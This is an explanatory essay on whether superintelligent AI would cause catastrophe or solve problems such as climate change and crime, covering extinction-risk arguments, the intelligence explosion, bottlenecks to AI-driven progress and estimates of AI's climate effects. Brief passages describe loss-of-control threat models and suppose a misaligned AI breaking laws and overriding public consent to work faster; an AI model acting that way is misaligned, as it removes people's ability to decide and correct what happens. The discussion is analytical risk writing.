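# Superintelligent AI: would it bring catastrophe or solve human problems such as climate change and crime?

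## What are the promise and the fear about superintelligent machines?

A superintelligent machine would be an artificial intelligence (AI) system much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including physics, negotiation and building AI. Several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, are working towards such systems. Supporters expect the machines to cure diseases, halt climate change and end scarcity. Critics expect people to lose control of them, and some expect everyone to die as a result. Both expectations go back to the 1960s, and quite often the same person has held both.

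### Terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches human ability across most cognitive tasks, a lower bar than superintelligence. *The Problem* (2024), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI, describes the leading companies' goal as a system that can do anything a human can, from theoretical physics to handling a social situation. The step from AGI to superintelligence may be short, because building AI is itself a cognitive task. A system that can do it could work on its own successor, and that successor could work on the next one. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement.

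An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a collapse that permanently destroys humanity's prospects. This follows a definition that the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2002. In *Existential Risk*, a lecture at Gresham College in London, Silk (2018) presented that definition with a list of examples, including asteroid impact, nuclear holocaust and badly programmed AI. A war that killed a billion people would not meet the definition if the survivors rebuilt, because the damage to humanity's prospects would not be permanent.

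AI could do harm on that scale through misalignment or misuse. A system is misaligned if it pursues goals its makers and users did not intend. The computer scientist Stuart Russell traces this problem to the difficulty of specifying objectives completely and correctly. In a comment printed at the front of Russell's *Human Compatible*, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio describes machines that "do what we ask but not what we really intend". Misuse is harm done by people who use AI as a tool, as when someone has an obedient system help with a biological weapon. The two problems call for different precautions. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) ties misuse to the safeguards that developers put around a model, and loss of control to how carefully they train it and how well they can look inside it. Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, so his own company is responsible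 for such precautions.

A person's p(doom), a slang term that has become standard, is the probability they give to AI causing an existential catastrophe. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize winner whose work underlies much of modern AI, puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent, according to Common Dreams, a progressive news site. Such estimates are judgements, because there are no past superintelligences from which to calculate a failure rate.

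### Three answers

Would superintelligent AI bring catastrophe, or would it solve human problems? People give three main answers.

The bleakest fear is that AI causes human extinction. MIRI's research scientists believe that if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI this decade, the result will be an unprecedented catastrophe. Far more people accept the weaker claim in the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Someone can sign that statement while thinking the risk is quite small, since even a small chance of extinction is worth a great deal of effort to reduce. The many expert signatures are therefore poor evidence that MIRI is right, though they are good evidence that the worry is respectable. To support its stronger position, MIRI must give a reason to think that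 a very intelligent machine would not come to want what people want. The usual reason is the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal.

The second answer is that AI removes humanity's problems. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, greatly speed up economic growth and bring "a renaissance of democracy and freedom". That passage doesn't mention climate change or crime. According to Common Dreams, other supporters promise help with the climate, an end to scarcity and discoveries that would otherwise take centuries. The reasoning is that if a problem persists because nobody has been clever enough to solve it, a much cleverer machine should solve it. The promise is therefore strongest for something like an untreatable cancer and weaker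 where people already know what would help but don't do it.

The third answer is that AI adds to the problems people already have and changes them, for better or worse. This answer doesn't assume that superintelligence will ever arrive. Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, a physicist at the University of New Hampshire, denies that it is coming and says the danger lies in the people who own the technology. Common Dreams, which quoted her, pointed to systems that can already carry out mass surveillance, manipulate opinion and monitor workers. Present AI also has benefits. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, credits it with helping to find treatments for diseases and defend against cyber threats. Attackers can use such skills too, and Amodei lists cyberattacks among the main forms of misuse.

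The third answer could also end in catastrophe. Researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) warn that attention to sudden disasters can hide slower dangers, such as creeping poverty or pollution, that build to catastrophe without anyone noticing. They call these "boring apocalypses", a phrase from Liu, Lauta and Maas. The answers can therefore overlap. A society might enjoy cheap medicine for twenty years while its institutions weakened, and then fail to survive a shock it would once have absorbed.

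### From Good to Russell

I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, described both the promise and the fear in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), before any machine existed that could justify either. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, leading to an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

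People often drop the condition when they quote Good. The collection organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's* ends the sentence at "ever make", so it reads as pure promise. The same collection opens with Good's claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He seems to have changed his mind later in life, when, according to the You On AI Field Guide's *I. J. Good*, he went from "survival" to "extinction". That guide is a secondary source and rather sensational in tone.

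Good's claim that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow from his definition is too strong. Suppose the first machine designs a successor better than itself by an amount *d*, and each later generation gains *r* times as much as the one before. If *r* is less than 1, the total gain approaches a limit of *d*/(1 − *r*). With *r* at one half, all the later generations together add only as much as the first step did. If *r* is 1 or more, the gains never level off. Good's definition does not specify *r*, which depends on things he did not discuss, such as whether each improvement is harder to find than the last. Even a limited total gain could leave people far behind if *d* is large.

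The title of Eliezer Yudkowsky's (2008) chapter, *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, reflects both halves of Good's thought. Yudkowsky had co-founded the institute that became MIRI, and the chapter appeared in an Oxford volume on global catastrophic risks that Bostrom edited with Milan Ćirković. It opens by arguing that the greatest danger of AI is that people conclude too early that they understand it. In the draft of the chapter, Yudkowsky (2006) compared the subject with evolution, citing the biologist Jacques Monod's remark that everybody thinks he understands evolution. The published abstract adds that there were no empirical data to quantify the risks, and that cognitive biases fill the gap. This is awkward for everyone in the debate, including Yudkowsky's own institute, because confident forecasts of either doom or abundance depend on knowing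 how a kind of mind that nobody has yet observed would behave.

That institute nevertheless made Good's explosion the centre of its work. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, retells his argument and gives the institute's aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe resulting from such an explosion. Good had looked forward to the process on a condition, and they saw meeting that condition as the main problem.

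Stuart Russell, a mainstream computer scientist who co-wrote the field's best-known textbook, reached a similar view. In a 2013 talk at the Dulwich Picture Gallery in London, he asked what the most consequential event in humanity's future might be. His candidates included a cure for ageing, faster-than-light travel and a catastrophe such as runaway climate change, and he chose superintelligent AI. According to SuperSummary, a study-guide site with a synopsis of his book *Human Compatible*, he chose it because it would subsume all the others. A machine that much cleverer than people could find the cure for ageing, or the way to avert the climate disaster, if either exists. He said success would be the biggest event in human history "and perhaps the last".

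Russell ranked events by how much would follow from them. He did not claim that an AI disaster is likelier than a climate disaster, or that governments should neglect climate change to deal with AI. His ranking also assumes that intelligence produced everything valuable in civilisation, so that more intelligence would produce more of value. Someone who credits much of that value to cooperation, law or luck will find it less obvious that superintelligence belongs at the top.

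### The argument in late 2026

For most of this history superintelligent machines were hypothetical, but by the autumn of 2026 people who run AI companies were writing as though such machines were nearly here. In September, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, now saw "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

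On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, announced in a post on X that "superintelligence is arriving". He was responding to Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, who had just said that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026) quotes Wang's argument that models no longer lack the intelligence to greatly surpass humanity in every field, only "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation". He added that AI research is far less demanding than the Riemann Hypothesis, so models will probably automate it, improve themselves and then speed up work in biology, weapons and economics beyond the pace people can follow. He doubted that humanity could keep control of a system a thousand times more capable than people in every field.

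This is Good's argument with a date added, and it is weak at the same point. The proof looks sound. The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* reports that it has passed several computer checks and that, according to *Scientific American*, independent mathematicians consider it almost certainly valid, although Common Dreams still described the claim as unverified. But a proof is an unusual achievement because a computer can check every line, whereas a new drug needs trials and a new reactor has to be built. Wang's own list of remaining gaps includes experimentation, which may be most of the work in the fields where people want help. Mint's *Elon Musk says 'super intelligence has arrived' as Meta AI chief warns* reports that Musk went further than Wang on the same day, declaring that "unequivocal super intelligence has arrived". That is at best premature by the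 definition used here, which requires superiority in practically every field, not only in mathematics.

Wang also objected to his own industry treating superintelligence as inevitable and safety as the only question left. "This path is not inevitable", he wrote a day later, in a post that ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) reproduces. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, agreed with Wang's main point but noted that Wang had not said that Meta would slow down or stop, or that governments should make it do so.

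Two more statements followed at the end of the month. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for limits on how smart superintelligence may become relative to people. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) gives the company's reason: even a perfectly aligned system could slip beyond human control. This worry is distinct from misalignment and misuse, because a machine might want exactly what its users want and still leave them unable to understand or meaningfully decide what happens next. In the second of his two essays on pace, Amodei proposed legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, though he still considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable. He rejected the idea that AI is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, and argued that careful choices can make the risks very small.

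The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz replied on 2 December in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complaining that Amodei asserts that AI will turn out well if everyone does their jobs but doesn't really argue for it. The complaint is fair up to a point. Amodei is surely right that the size of the risk depends on what people do, but it doesn't follow that anything they can do would make it small. Amodei, Altman and Wang also have products to sell, and warning that a product may soon be the most powerful thing in history can help advertise it. On the other hand, sellers do not usually ask for limits that would cost them money, as limits on these companies' best models would.

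### Why climate change and crime

Climate change and crime both appear in popular lists of what superintelligence might fix, and they are hard in different ways. Climate change is a physical problem with a political cause. Greenhouse gases warm the planet regardless of what people believe or vote for, and scientists can measure the warming, but the gases come from billions of decisions about energy, food and transport. In a preface to a book on the planet's future, the astronomer Martin Rees writes that humanity's collective demands on energy and resources are unsustainable without new technology, but warns in the same passage that new technologies could pose severe threats if people misapply them. A machine might invent a far cheaper battery, but people would still have to close the coal plant, and workers there would lose their jobs. Climate change is therefore a good test of how much of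 a problem intelligence alone can solve.

Unlike climate change, crime is defined by law. Theft and murder do real harm, but an act is a crime only where the law forbids it. Selling whisky was legal in most American states in 1910, a federal crime in 1925 and legal again in most states by 1935. A legislature could eliminate all crime by repealing the criminal code, but that wouldn't make anyone safer. A machine told to end crime would therefore need to know which acts the law should forbid and how much surveillance and punishment people will accept to reduce them, and experiments can't settle those questions.

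## When does AI solve a problem, and when does it cause one?

Climate change and crime persist for different reasons, and a superintelligent AI could end either one only by overcoming whatever keeps it unsolved. A problem can persist because nobody knows how to solve it, people lack the physical means, they have not agreed on what to do, or somebody benefits from it.

Efforts to end malaria face all four obstacles. Scientists have not found a vaccine that gives lasting protection in a single dose. Poor districts lack the clinics, refrigerators and roads to deliver existing vaccines. Biologists may be able to wipe out malarial mosquitoes with a gene drive, a genetic change that spreads itself through a wild population. But mosquitoes fly across borders, so neighbouring countries would have to agree to it. An official who sells donated medicine for his own profit makes more money if the disease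 continues.

Greater intelligence helps most when the obstacle is missing knowledge. It helps more slowly when the obstacle is a lack of physical means, because somebody still has to build the factory that a machine designs. When people disagree, a clever mediator can sometimes find terms they had overlooked. Suppose a dam would be worth $10 million to one town and cost the town downstream $3 million. The first town could pay the second $4 million, and both would come out ahead. If the dam were worth only $2 million, no payment could satisfy both towns, however clever the mediator.

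A problem can also persist long after the discovery that would solve it. Edward Jenner showed in 1796 that cowpox protected people against smallpox, yet the last natural case of smallpox occurred in 1977. Later inventions helped, including a freeze-dried vaccine that survived tropical heat, but for much of that time the main shortages were of money, vaccinators and cooperative governments.

### Amodei on the returns to intelligence

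In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei asked how much extra intelligence would help if AI development went well. He used the economic idea of marginal returns. An air force needs both planes and pilots, so once it runs out of planes, another pilot adds nothing. Extra intelligence likewise stops helping when something else is in short supply. The AI he had in mind would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and run as millions of copies, working at 10 to 100 times human speed. He thought it could arrive as early as 2026.

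He listed five things that could hold such a system back. The outside world runs at its own speed, so cells take days to grow however clever the biologist is. Data may be lacking, as in particle physics, where theorists have too few accelerator results to choose between their many theories. Some systems are chaotic, and even a huge gain in intelligence would extend a forecast of them only slightly. Human laws, habits and governments slow things down. Physical laws such as the speed of light set absolute limits.

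Only one of the five factors concerns people. Amodei's examples of it, such as the rules for clinical trials and misplaced fears of nuclear power, mostly show people getting in the way of something useful. The category doesn't distinguish voters who don't understand a policy from those who understand it and stand to lose their jobs.

His boldest estimate is for biology and medicine, where he expects AI to deliver the next 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10. He thinks that more than half of all progress in the field comes from about one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or altering living things. He also thinks more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. One of his examples is CRISPR, a gene-editing technique adapted from the immune system of bacteria. He writes that scientists had known of this system since the 1980s but took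 another 25 years to realise they could edit genes with it.

That delay is weaker evidence than it looks, because biologists were short of data for much of the 25 years, and a shortage of data is one of the limits Amodei lists. They noticed the odd repeated sequences in 1987, but couldn't tell what they were for until the mid-2000s, when databases held enough viral genomes for them to see that the bacteria were storing pieces of viral DNA.

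He is less confident about problems that depend less on laboratory research. AI might help poor countries' economies grow by 20 per cent a year, but he calls this a dream scenario and warns that corruption and weak institutions are obstacles. He sees no strong reason to expect AI to promote peace or democracy, because it can help both sides in a conflict.

### The bottleneck formula

Amodei's question can be put as arithmetic. Let a project take one unit of time, with a share *f* going on thinking and the rest, 1 − *f*, on everything else, such as growing cells, pouring concrete and holding hearings. If AI speeds up the thinking *s* times, that part now takes *f*/*s*, and the whole project goes

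1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

times faster. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much a program would gain from extra processors.

| Share of time spent thinking | Speed-up if thinking is 10 times faster | Speed-up if thinking is 1,000 times faster | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |

If thinking takes up a share *f* of a project's time, the most that faster thinking can speed up the project is 1/(1 − *f*) times, which would require thinking to take no time. When thinking is half the work, making it 1,000 times faster instead of 10 times faster makes little difference to the whole project. For a project to go ten times faster, thinking must take up at least nine tenths of the time, or AI must shorten the rest as well.

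The share of a vaccine's development time spent on design depends on when you start counting. Moderna's scientists designed their COVID-19 vaccine about two days after seeing the virus's genome in January 2020. Amodei says such vaccines took nine months to be approved, so design took less than 1 per cent of that time, and doing it instantly would have saved only two days. If you count from the first research on mRNA medicines, decades earlier, the share must be larger, though much of that time was also spent on experiments.

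The formula describes one project, but AI could run thousands in parallel. This explains why Amodei is open to the idea of 1,000 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years but very sceptical of 100 years in one, even though 1,000 years in ten would be the same hundredfold acceleration. Each line of research needs some experiments done in sequence, and running other lines in parallel doesn't shorten the time these take.

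A superintelligence might also speed up the work that isn't thinking. If that work went *k* times faster, the overall speed-up would be 1/((1 − *f*)/*k* + *f*/*s*). With *f* at one half, *s* at 1,000 and *k* at 5, the project would go about ten times faster instead of twice as fast. Amodei expects gains of this kind to come gradually, for instance from laboratory methods that replace animal experiments. Much of the slowness of clinical trials comes from testing drugs that barely work, so better drugs would help too. As a rule of thumb, a trial needs a ninth as many patients to show that a drug works if the drug's effect is three times as large.

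People disagree about how far this could go. In *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a discussion of Amodei's essay on the forum LessWrong, a commenter quotes his view that AI will probably improve itself but that other factors will limit the effect, and replies that nobody can be confident those factors can't be sped up or bypassed. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go further in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On the book's website, *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?* explains that they can't say which technologies a superintelligence would invent, but find it easier to predict that it would come close to the limits of what is physically possible.

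Those limits leave a lot of room, since nothing in physics requires a drug trial to last for years. But approaching them would take measurements that nobody has made yet, and the first round would have to use existing equipment. A superintelligence would therefore probably start near the ceiling in the table and rise above it later, though nobody knows when.

An AI could shorten the time that people take by ignoring them, for example by cancelling a public inquiry. Amodei counts laws and consent as limits because an aligned AI would not want to break laws or harm people. A misaligned AI might be willing to do both, which could let it work faster but would also make it dangerous.

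### Problems without an agreed solution

So far it has been easy to say what a solution would be. In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973), Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who taught design and city planning at Berkeley, argued that in social policy it usually isn't. They called social problems "wicked", in contrast to the "tame" problems that science had developed to deal with. A chess problem is tame because everyone accepts the definition of checkmate. A wicked problem has no definitive formulation, and answers to it are better or worse, never true or false. Another of the ten characteristics they listed is that planners can't learn by trial and error, so every attempt counts. For example, a city that builds a motorway through a neighbourhood can't restore the neighbourhood and try a railway instead.

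Rittel and Webber also denied that a pluralistic society has any "undisputable public good". Voting theory has an exact example, from Condorcet in the eighteenth century. Suppose a town can afford only one of a clinic, a school or a bridge. A third of the voters rank them in that order, another third prefer the school, then the bridge, then the clinic, and the rest prefer the bridge, then the clinic, then the school. Two thirds of the voters prefer the clinic to the school, two thirds the school to the bridge, and two thirds the bridge to the clinic. A superintelligence could not find an option that a majority prefers to each of the others, because none exists.

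But Rittel and Webber went too far in writing that the search for a scientific basis for social policy "is bound to fail". Companies defended leaded petrol for decades, but once scientists had shown that lead harms children, country after country banned it. Algeria, the last to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021, and hardly anyone wants it back. A wicked problem may also have tame parts. People may never agree on what makes a health service just, but a machine that found a cheap cure for diabetes would still make their disagreement much less urgent.

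In *What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, the philosopher Tanya de Villiers-Botha (2025) raises a similar doubt about superintelligence itself. She complains that enthusiasts say very little about how superhuman abilities would solve humanity's main problems. Many of these problems, she argues, are hard because large numbers of people and organisations would have to stop acting in their own short-term interest. A solution would have to work, be morally acceptable to everyone and come in time, and perhaps no such solution exists. She also doubts that greater overall intelligence is always useful. Animals have different kinds of intelligence suited to their circumstances, and a machine could excel at some kinds but lack the ones a particular problem needs.

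Her complaint is fair to Altman, who in 2024 listed fixing the climate alongside establishing a space colony and discovering all of physics. It is less fair to Amodei, who explains how AI might speed up medicine, although his account becomes less detailed as he moves towards politics. Her doubts that a superintelligence will arrive soon now look weaker than her argument about coordination, which would hold even if one arrived tomorrow.

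Her requirement that a solution be acceptable to everyone is too strict. Few laws would meet it, and inventions can reduce how much agreement people need. Amodei's example is the mobile phone, which spread across sub-Saharan Africa through the market, without philanthropy. No government had to persuade the public to pay for copper wires to every village. Knowledge can therefore sometimes make up for a lack of means or agreement, but not where two countries want the same island.

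### Accident, misuse and structural harm

AI can also cause problems even when no person or machine wants them. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) distinguish misuse, such as faking a video of a politician, from two other kinds of risk, accidents and structural harm. An accident happens when a system behaves in a way nobody intended, such as a self-driving car misreading the road. A misaligned superintelligence would be an extreme case. Structural harm happens when the technology changes people's circumstances and incentives so that sensible, well-meaning decisions lead to a bad result.

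Their historical example is the European railway system in 1914. According to a prominent but contested interpretation, interlocking timetables forced a country to mobilise its army quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis into a world war. The trains worked as they should, and many of the decisions were defensive.

AI could also raise the risk of nuclear war, even if no AI system took part in the fighting. A nuclear-armed country deters attack by keeping missiles that would survive a first strike, some of them on submarines that are hard to find. If AI made submarines easier to track, the country might fear losing its missiles and feel pressure to strike first in a crisis.

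The three kinds of harm can overlap. Early in 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, and commentators at first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected her early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than competitors' cars. They were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project.

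A structural explanation can let the engineers off too lightly. In the LessWrong discussion *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one side held that disasters due to negligence are not really accidents. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas the word "structural" implies that no particular person or organisation was at fault. This is misleading in the Uber case, because the engineers gave in to a pressure they could have resisted.

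Competition also makes it hard to say who caused a harm. If five companies are each ready to release an unsafe product because any of the others might, one company holding back makes the public no safer, since the other four still go ahead. If all five go ahead, each can truthfully say that its release made no difference, although the five releases together caused all the damage. Zwetsloot and Dafoe conclude that in such cases changing everyone's behaviour together is often the most effective policy, and sometimes the only one. Their example is the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

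### Net effect and the choice of baseline

Most real uses of AI do some good and some harm, so a fair verdict has to count both. The net effect of AI is the difference between the world with AI and the same world without it. Nobody can observe the world without AI, so anyone judging the net effect has to estimate what that world would be like. This estimate is called the baseline.

Whether AI has reduced cancer deaths depends on the baseline used. According to Amodei, cancer death rates have fallen by about 2 per cent a year for decades. If the rate today is 100 and that trend continues without any special help from AI, the rate will be about 82 in ten years. Suppose that AI arrives and the rate after ten years is 85. An AI company could claim success because the rate has fallen by 15 per cent, but it is still 3 points higher than it would have been under the earlier trend, perhaps because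 hospitals spent money on software that would otherwise have gone on screening. In that case, AI's net effect is harmful.

Suppose AI succeeds as well as Amodei thinks possible and cuts cancer deaths by 95 per cent within ten years. If today's rate is set at 100, it would then be 5, compared with 82 if the current trend continued. After a century, the trend alone would have brought the rate down to about 13, only 8 points higher. Most of the benefit of AI would therefore come from reaching a low rate sooner, which would prevent many deaths in the meantime.

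People who disagree about AI often use different baselines. A company may compare its product with a world that has no AI, while a critic compares it with the same product after another year of safety testing. Both comparisons can be accurate, but only the critic's helps a legislator decide whether to require the extra year. Another common baseline is a world in which a rival builds the system anyway. That may be realistic for a single company, but a government that can restrain all the companies at once has no reason to accept it.

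Almost any harm can look small if the baseline is pessimistic enough. De Villiers-Botha cites a 2024 report on Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, who favoured going all in on data centres for AI because, he said, the world would never meet its climate goals anyway. Even if he is right about the goals, missing them by more does more harm, so the relevant comparison is how much warmer the planet gets with the data centres than without them.

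## Does AI ease or worsen climate change?

AI adds to climate change through the electricity it uses, but it can cut emissions elsewhere by helping people burn less fuel and waste less food. According to published estimates, the possible savings are roughly ten times the emissions of data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. Data centres already emit carbon dioxide (CO2), but most of the savings are forecasts, and they depend on governments, companies and shoppers as well as on software.

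### How much AI could save

The economist Nicholas Stern and colleagues estimated in *Green and intelligent* (*npj Climate Action*, June 2025) that AI could cut emissions by 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes of CO2 equivalent a year by 2035. CO2 equivalent is a unit that converts methane and other gases into the amount of CO2 that would cause the same warming. The team studied electricity, meat and dairy, and light road vehicles, which together emitted 27.2 billion tonnes in 2023, about half the world total. The savings would equal 6 to 10 per cent of the world's 2023 emissions.

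Their method relies on the S-curve: sales of a successful new product tend to rise slowly, then fast, then level off. They graded low-carbon products on how affordable, attractive and easy to obtain they are, using a five-point scale from dark red (−2) to dark green (+2). They weighted the grades, partly on expert advice, to turn each of the 125 possible combinations into a single score, and matched each score to a market share using the history of similar products. They then graded the products as they expected them to be in 2035, with and without AI's help. They calculated the savings from the difference in market share and separate estimates of efficiency gains.

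Improving a product raises its market share most in the steep part of the adoption curve. Suppose, for illustration, that market share is 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), where *x* is the product's score for price and appeal. Raising the score by 1 takes the product from 10 per cent of the market to 23 per cent, or from 50 to 73, but only from 95 to 98. Stern and colleagues expect AI to do little for the adoption of solar and wind power, which already score well. They expect it to have a large effect on the adoption of substitutes for meat and dairy, which are still near the bottom of the curve.

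| Sector | Emissions in 2023 (billion tonnes) | AI's assumed contribution | Saving in 2035 (billion tonnes a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 15.3 | Up to 20% more output from existing solar and wind capacity | 1.8 |
| Meat and dairy | 8.7 | Tastier and cheaper substitutes | 0.9–3.0 |
| Light road vehicles | 3.2 | More shared journeys, cheaper batteries, better-placed chargers | 0.5–0.6 |
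| Total | 27.2 | | 3.2–5.4 |

Nearly all the uncertainty in the total comes from food. At the top of the range, more than half the savings come from people switching from meat and dairy to substitutes, which would take 27 to 50 per cent of the market, compared with 8 to 14 per cent without AI. The team calculate these sales by assuming that AI makes substitutes as cheap as the real thing in every category, but they don't show that it will. American shoppers bought less plant-based meat in the years after an early boom, so even the more modest scenario, with a share of 18 to 33 per cent, looks optimistic.

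The electricity figure also needs care. Software can forecast solar output and decide when to charge batteries, so that grid operators throw away less power. But a grid that wastes 5 per cent of its solar power could deliver only about 5 per cent more, even if software eliminated all the waste. The rest of a 20 per cent gain would have to come from elsewhere, such as wind turbines that turn to face the wind more accurately or break down less often.

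### What the estimate leaves out

Stern and colleagues exclude rebound effects, in which people use more of something because it has become more efficient. For instance, if AI makes shared taxis very cheap, some passengers will take them instead of the bus. They point out that rebounds can also help, since energy saved in a factory could power equipment that captures carbon.

AI itself has a large rebound effect. According to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (April 2026), the energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold each year. If everyone replaced ordinary web searches with simple AI queries, the queries would use less than 1 per cent of the electricity that data centres use now. Yet the electricity use of AI-focused data centres rose by 50 per cent in 2025. More people were using AI, and they were asking it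 to make videos or carry out long, multi-step tasks, which can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a short text answer.

The estimate also excludes AI's use in high-emission industries. Oil companies use AI to find deposits and get more out of existing wells. Burning a barrel of oil releases roughly 0.43 tonnes of CO2. If AI helped companies sell an extra million barrels a day, about 1 per cent of world output, and none of it displaced other oil, emissions would rise by nearly 160 million tonnes a year. That is close to what all the world's data centres emitted in 2024.

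Other omissions could make the estimate too low. It excludes savings in the other half of the world economy and any help AI might give to investors and policymakers. But the estimate can't settle AI's net effect, because it compares some of the benefits with only the most visible harm.

The IEA estimates that well-documented uses of AI could save 13 exajoules of energy a year by 2035, or 3 per cent of the world's final energy consumption, if companies and governments removed the barriers to using them. But AI could also make the world richer, and the extra economic activity could raise energy demand by 1 to 4 per cent. Together, these figures imply roughly anything from a 2 per cent fall in energy use to a 1 per cent rise, if we ignore small differences in how the IEA calculates the two percentages. The effect on emissions then depends mostly on whether the energy is clean. The IEA expects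 energy policy and technology to affect demand far more than any growth that AI brings.

The savings the IEA estimates are also smaller than Stern's. Supplying 13 exajoules releases about 0.7 billion tonnes of CO2 if the fuel is natural gas and about 1.2 billion if it is coal. The comparison is loose because the IEA's figure leaves out methane from cattle, but it suggests that Stern's lower limit of 3.2 billion tonnes is not cautious.

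Companies that sell AI have also paid for estimates. A study by Microsoft and the accountancy firm PwC estimated that AI could cut world emissions by 1.5 to 4 per cent by 2030, and one by Google and the Boston Consulting Group put the figure at 5 to 10 per cent, or 2.6 to 5.3 billion tonnes. Stern and colleagues object that neither study went through peer review or fully disclosed its methods, and that both came from providers of AI services. They also doubt that global economic models can capture social change on this scale.

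Those objections are sound, but the paper's own total is close to Google's, and outsiders can't fully check it either. Six of the eight authors work for Systemiq, a sustainability consultancy, which restricts access to the underlying data. However, the paper sets out its assumptions by sector, so a reader who doubts the figures for meat can subtract them. Without savings from food, the total falls to about 2.3 billion tonnes.

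### What data centres emit

The IEA reports that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, 17 per cent more than the year before, which implies about 415 TWh in 2024. Its central projection for 2030 has risen from 945 TWh in *AI is set to drive surging electricity demand from data centres* (April 2025) to 950 TWh a year later. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reports that the latest projection, in the agency's World Energy Outlook of November 2026, is 1,000 TWh. AI-focused centres account for about three quarters of the expected increase.

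The emissions from electricity use equal the amount of electricity used multiplied by its carbon intensity, the CO2 released for each unit generated. IEA analysts, writing in the Italian energy journal RiEnergia, put data centres' emissions at about 180 million tonnes a year. Dividing that by the 415 TWh data centres used in 2024 gives a carbon intensity of about 0.43 kilograms per kilowatt-hour.

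| Year | Electricity (TWh) | CO2 (million tonnes) | Basis for the CO2 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 415 | 180 | IEA analysts' estimate |
| 2025 | 485 | 210 | Carbon intensity as in 2024 |
| 2030 | 1,000 | 360 | Emissions 70% above 2025 |
| 2030 | 1,000 | 430 | Carbon intensity as in 2024 |

The lower figure for 2030 uses a projection from the same World Energy Outlook. According to Mint's *US, China lead AI expansion*, the IEA expects data-centre emissions to rise by 70 per cent over four years, more slowly than their electricity use, because the power supply is getting cleaner. Both figures overstate AI's share, since data centres also handle email, films and bank payments.

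The savings that Stern and colleagues describe are 9 to 15 times as large as 360 million tonnes. They cautiously put emissions from data centres and AI higher, at 0.4 to 1.6 billion tonnes in 2035, assuming fairly rapid growth and electricity that gets no cleaner after 2022. In April 2026 the IEA projected about 350 million tonnes for 2035, or 2 per cent of emissions from the world's electricity sector.

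The IEA's *Energy and AI* (2025) reports that the highest published projection of data centres' energy demand in 2030 was seven times the lowest and nearly twice the IEA's own fastest-growth case. The highest projection is roughly 2,400 TWh, which would produce about a billion tonnes of CO2 at the 2024 carbon intensity. Even then, data centres would emit less than a third of Stern's lowest estimate of the emissions AI could save. Whether AI helps the climate therefore depends much more on how many of those savings materialise than on how much electricity data centres use.

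The source of the electricity still matters. Mint reports that by 2030 coal will supply about half the power for AI data centres in China, and natural gas about 60 per cent in the United States. In the European Union, renewables will supply nearly 70 per cent of the power for data centres. If all the growth from 485 to 1,000 TWh came from coal, it would add about 500 million tonnes of CO2 a year. Gas would add about 200 million, and wind and solar very little.

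Technology companies signed about 40 per cent of all corporate contracts for renewable electricity in 2025, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. If a contract pays for a wind farm that nobody would otherwise have built, the data centre it supplies adds little to emissions. But if the wind farm would have been built anyway, the data centre uses clean power that could have replaced coal elsewhere.

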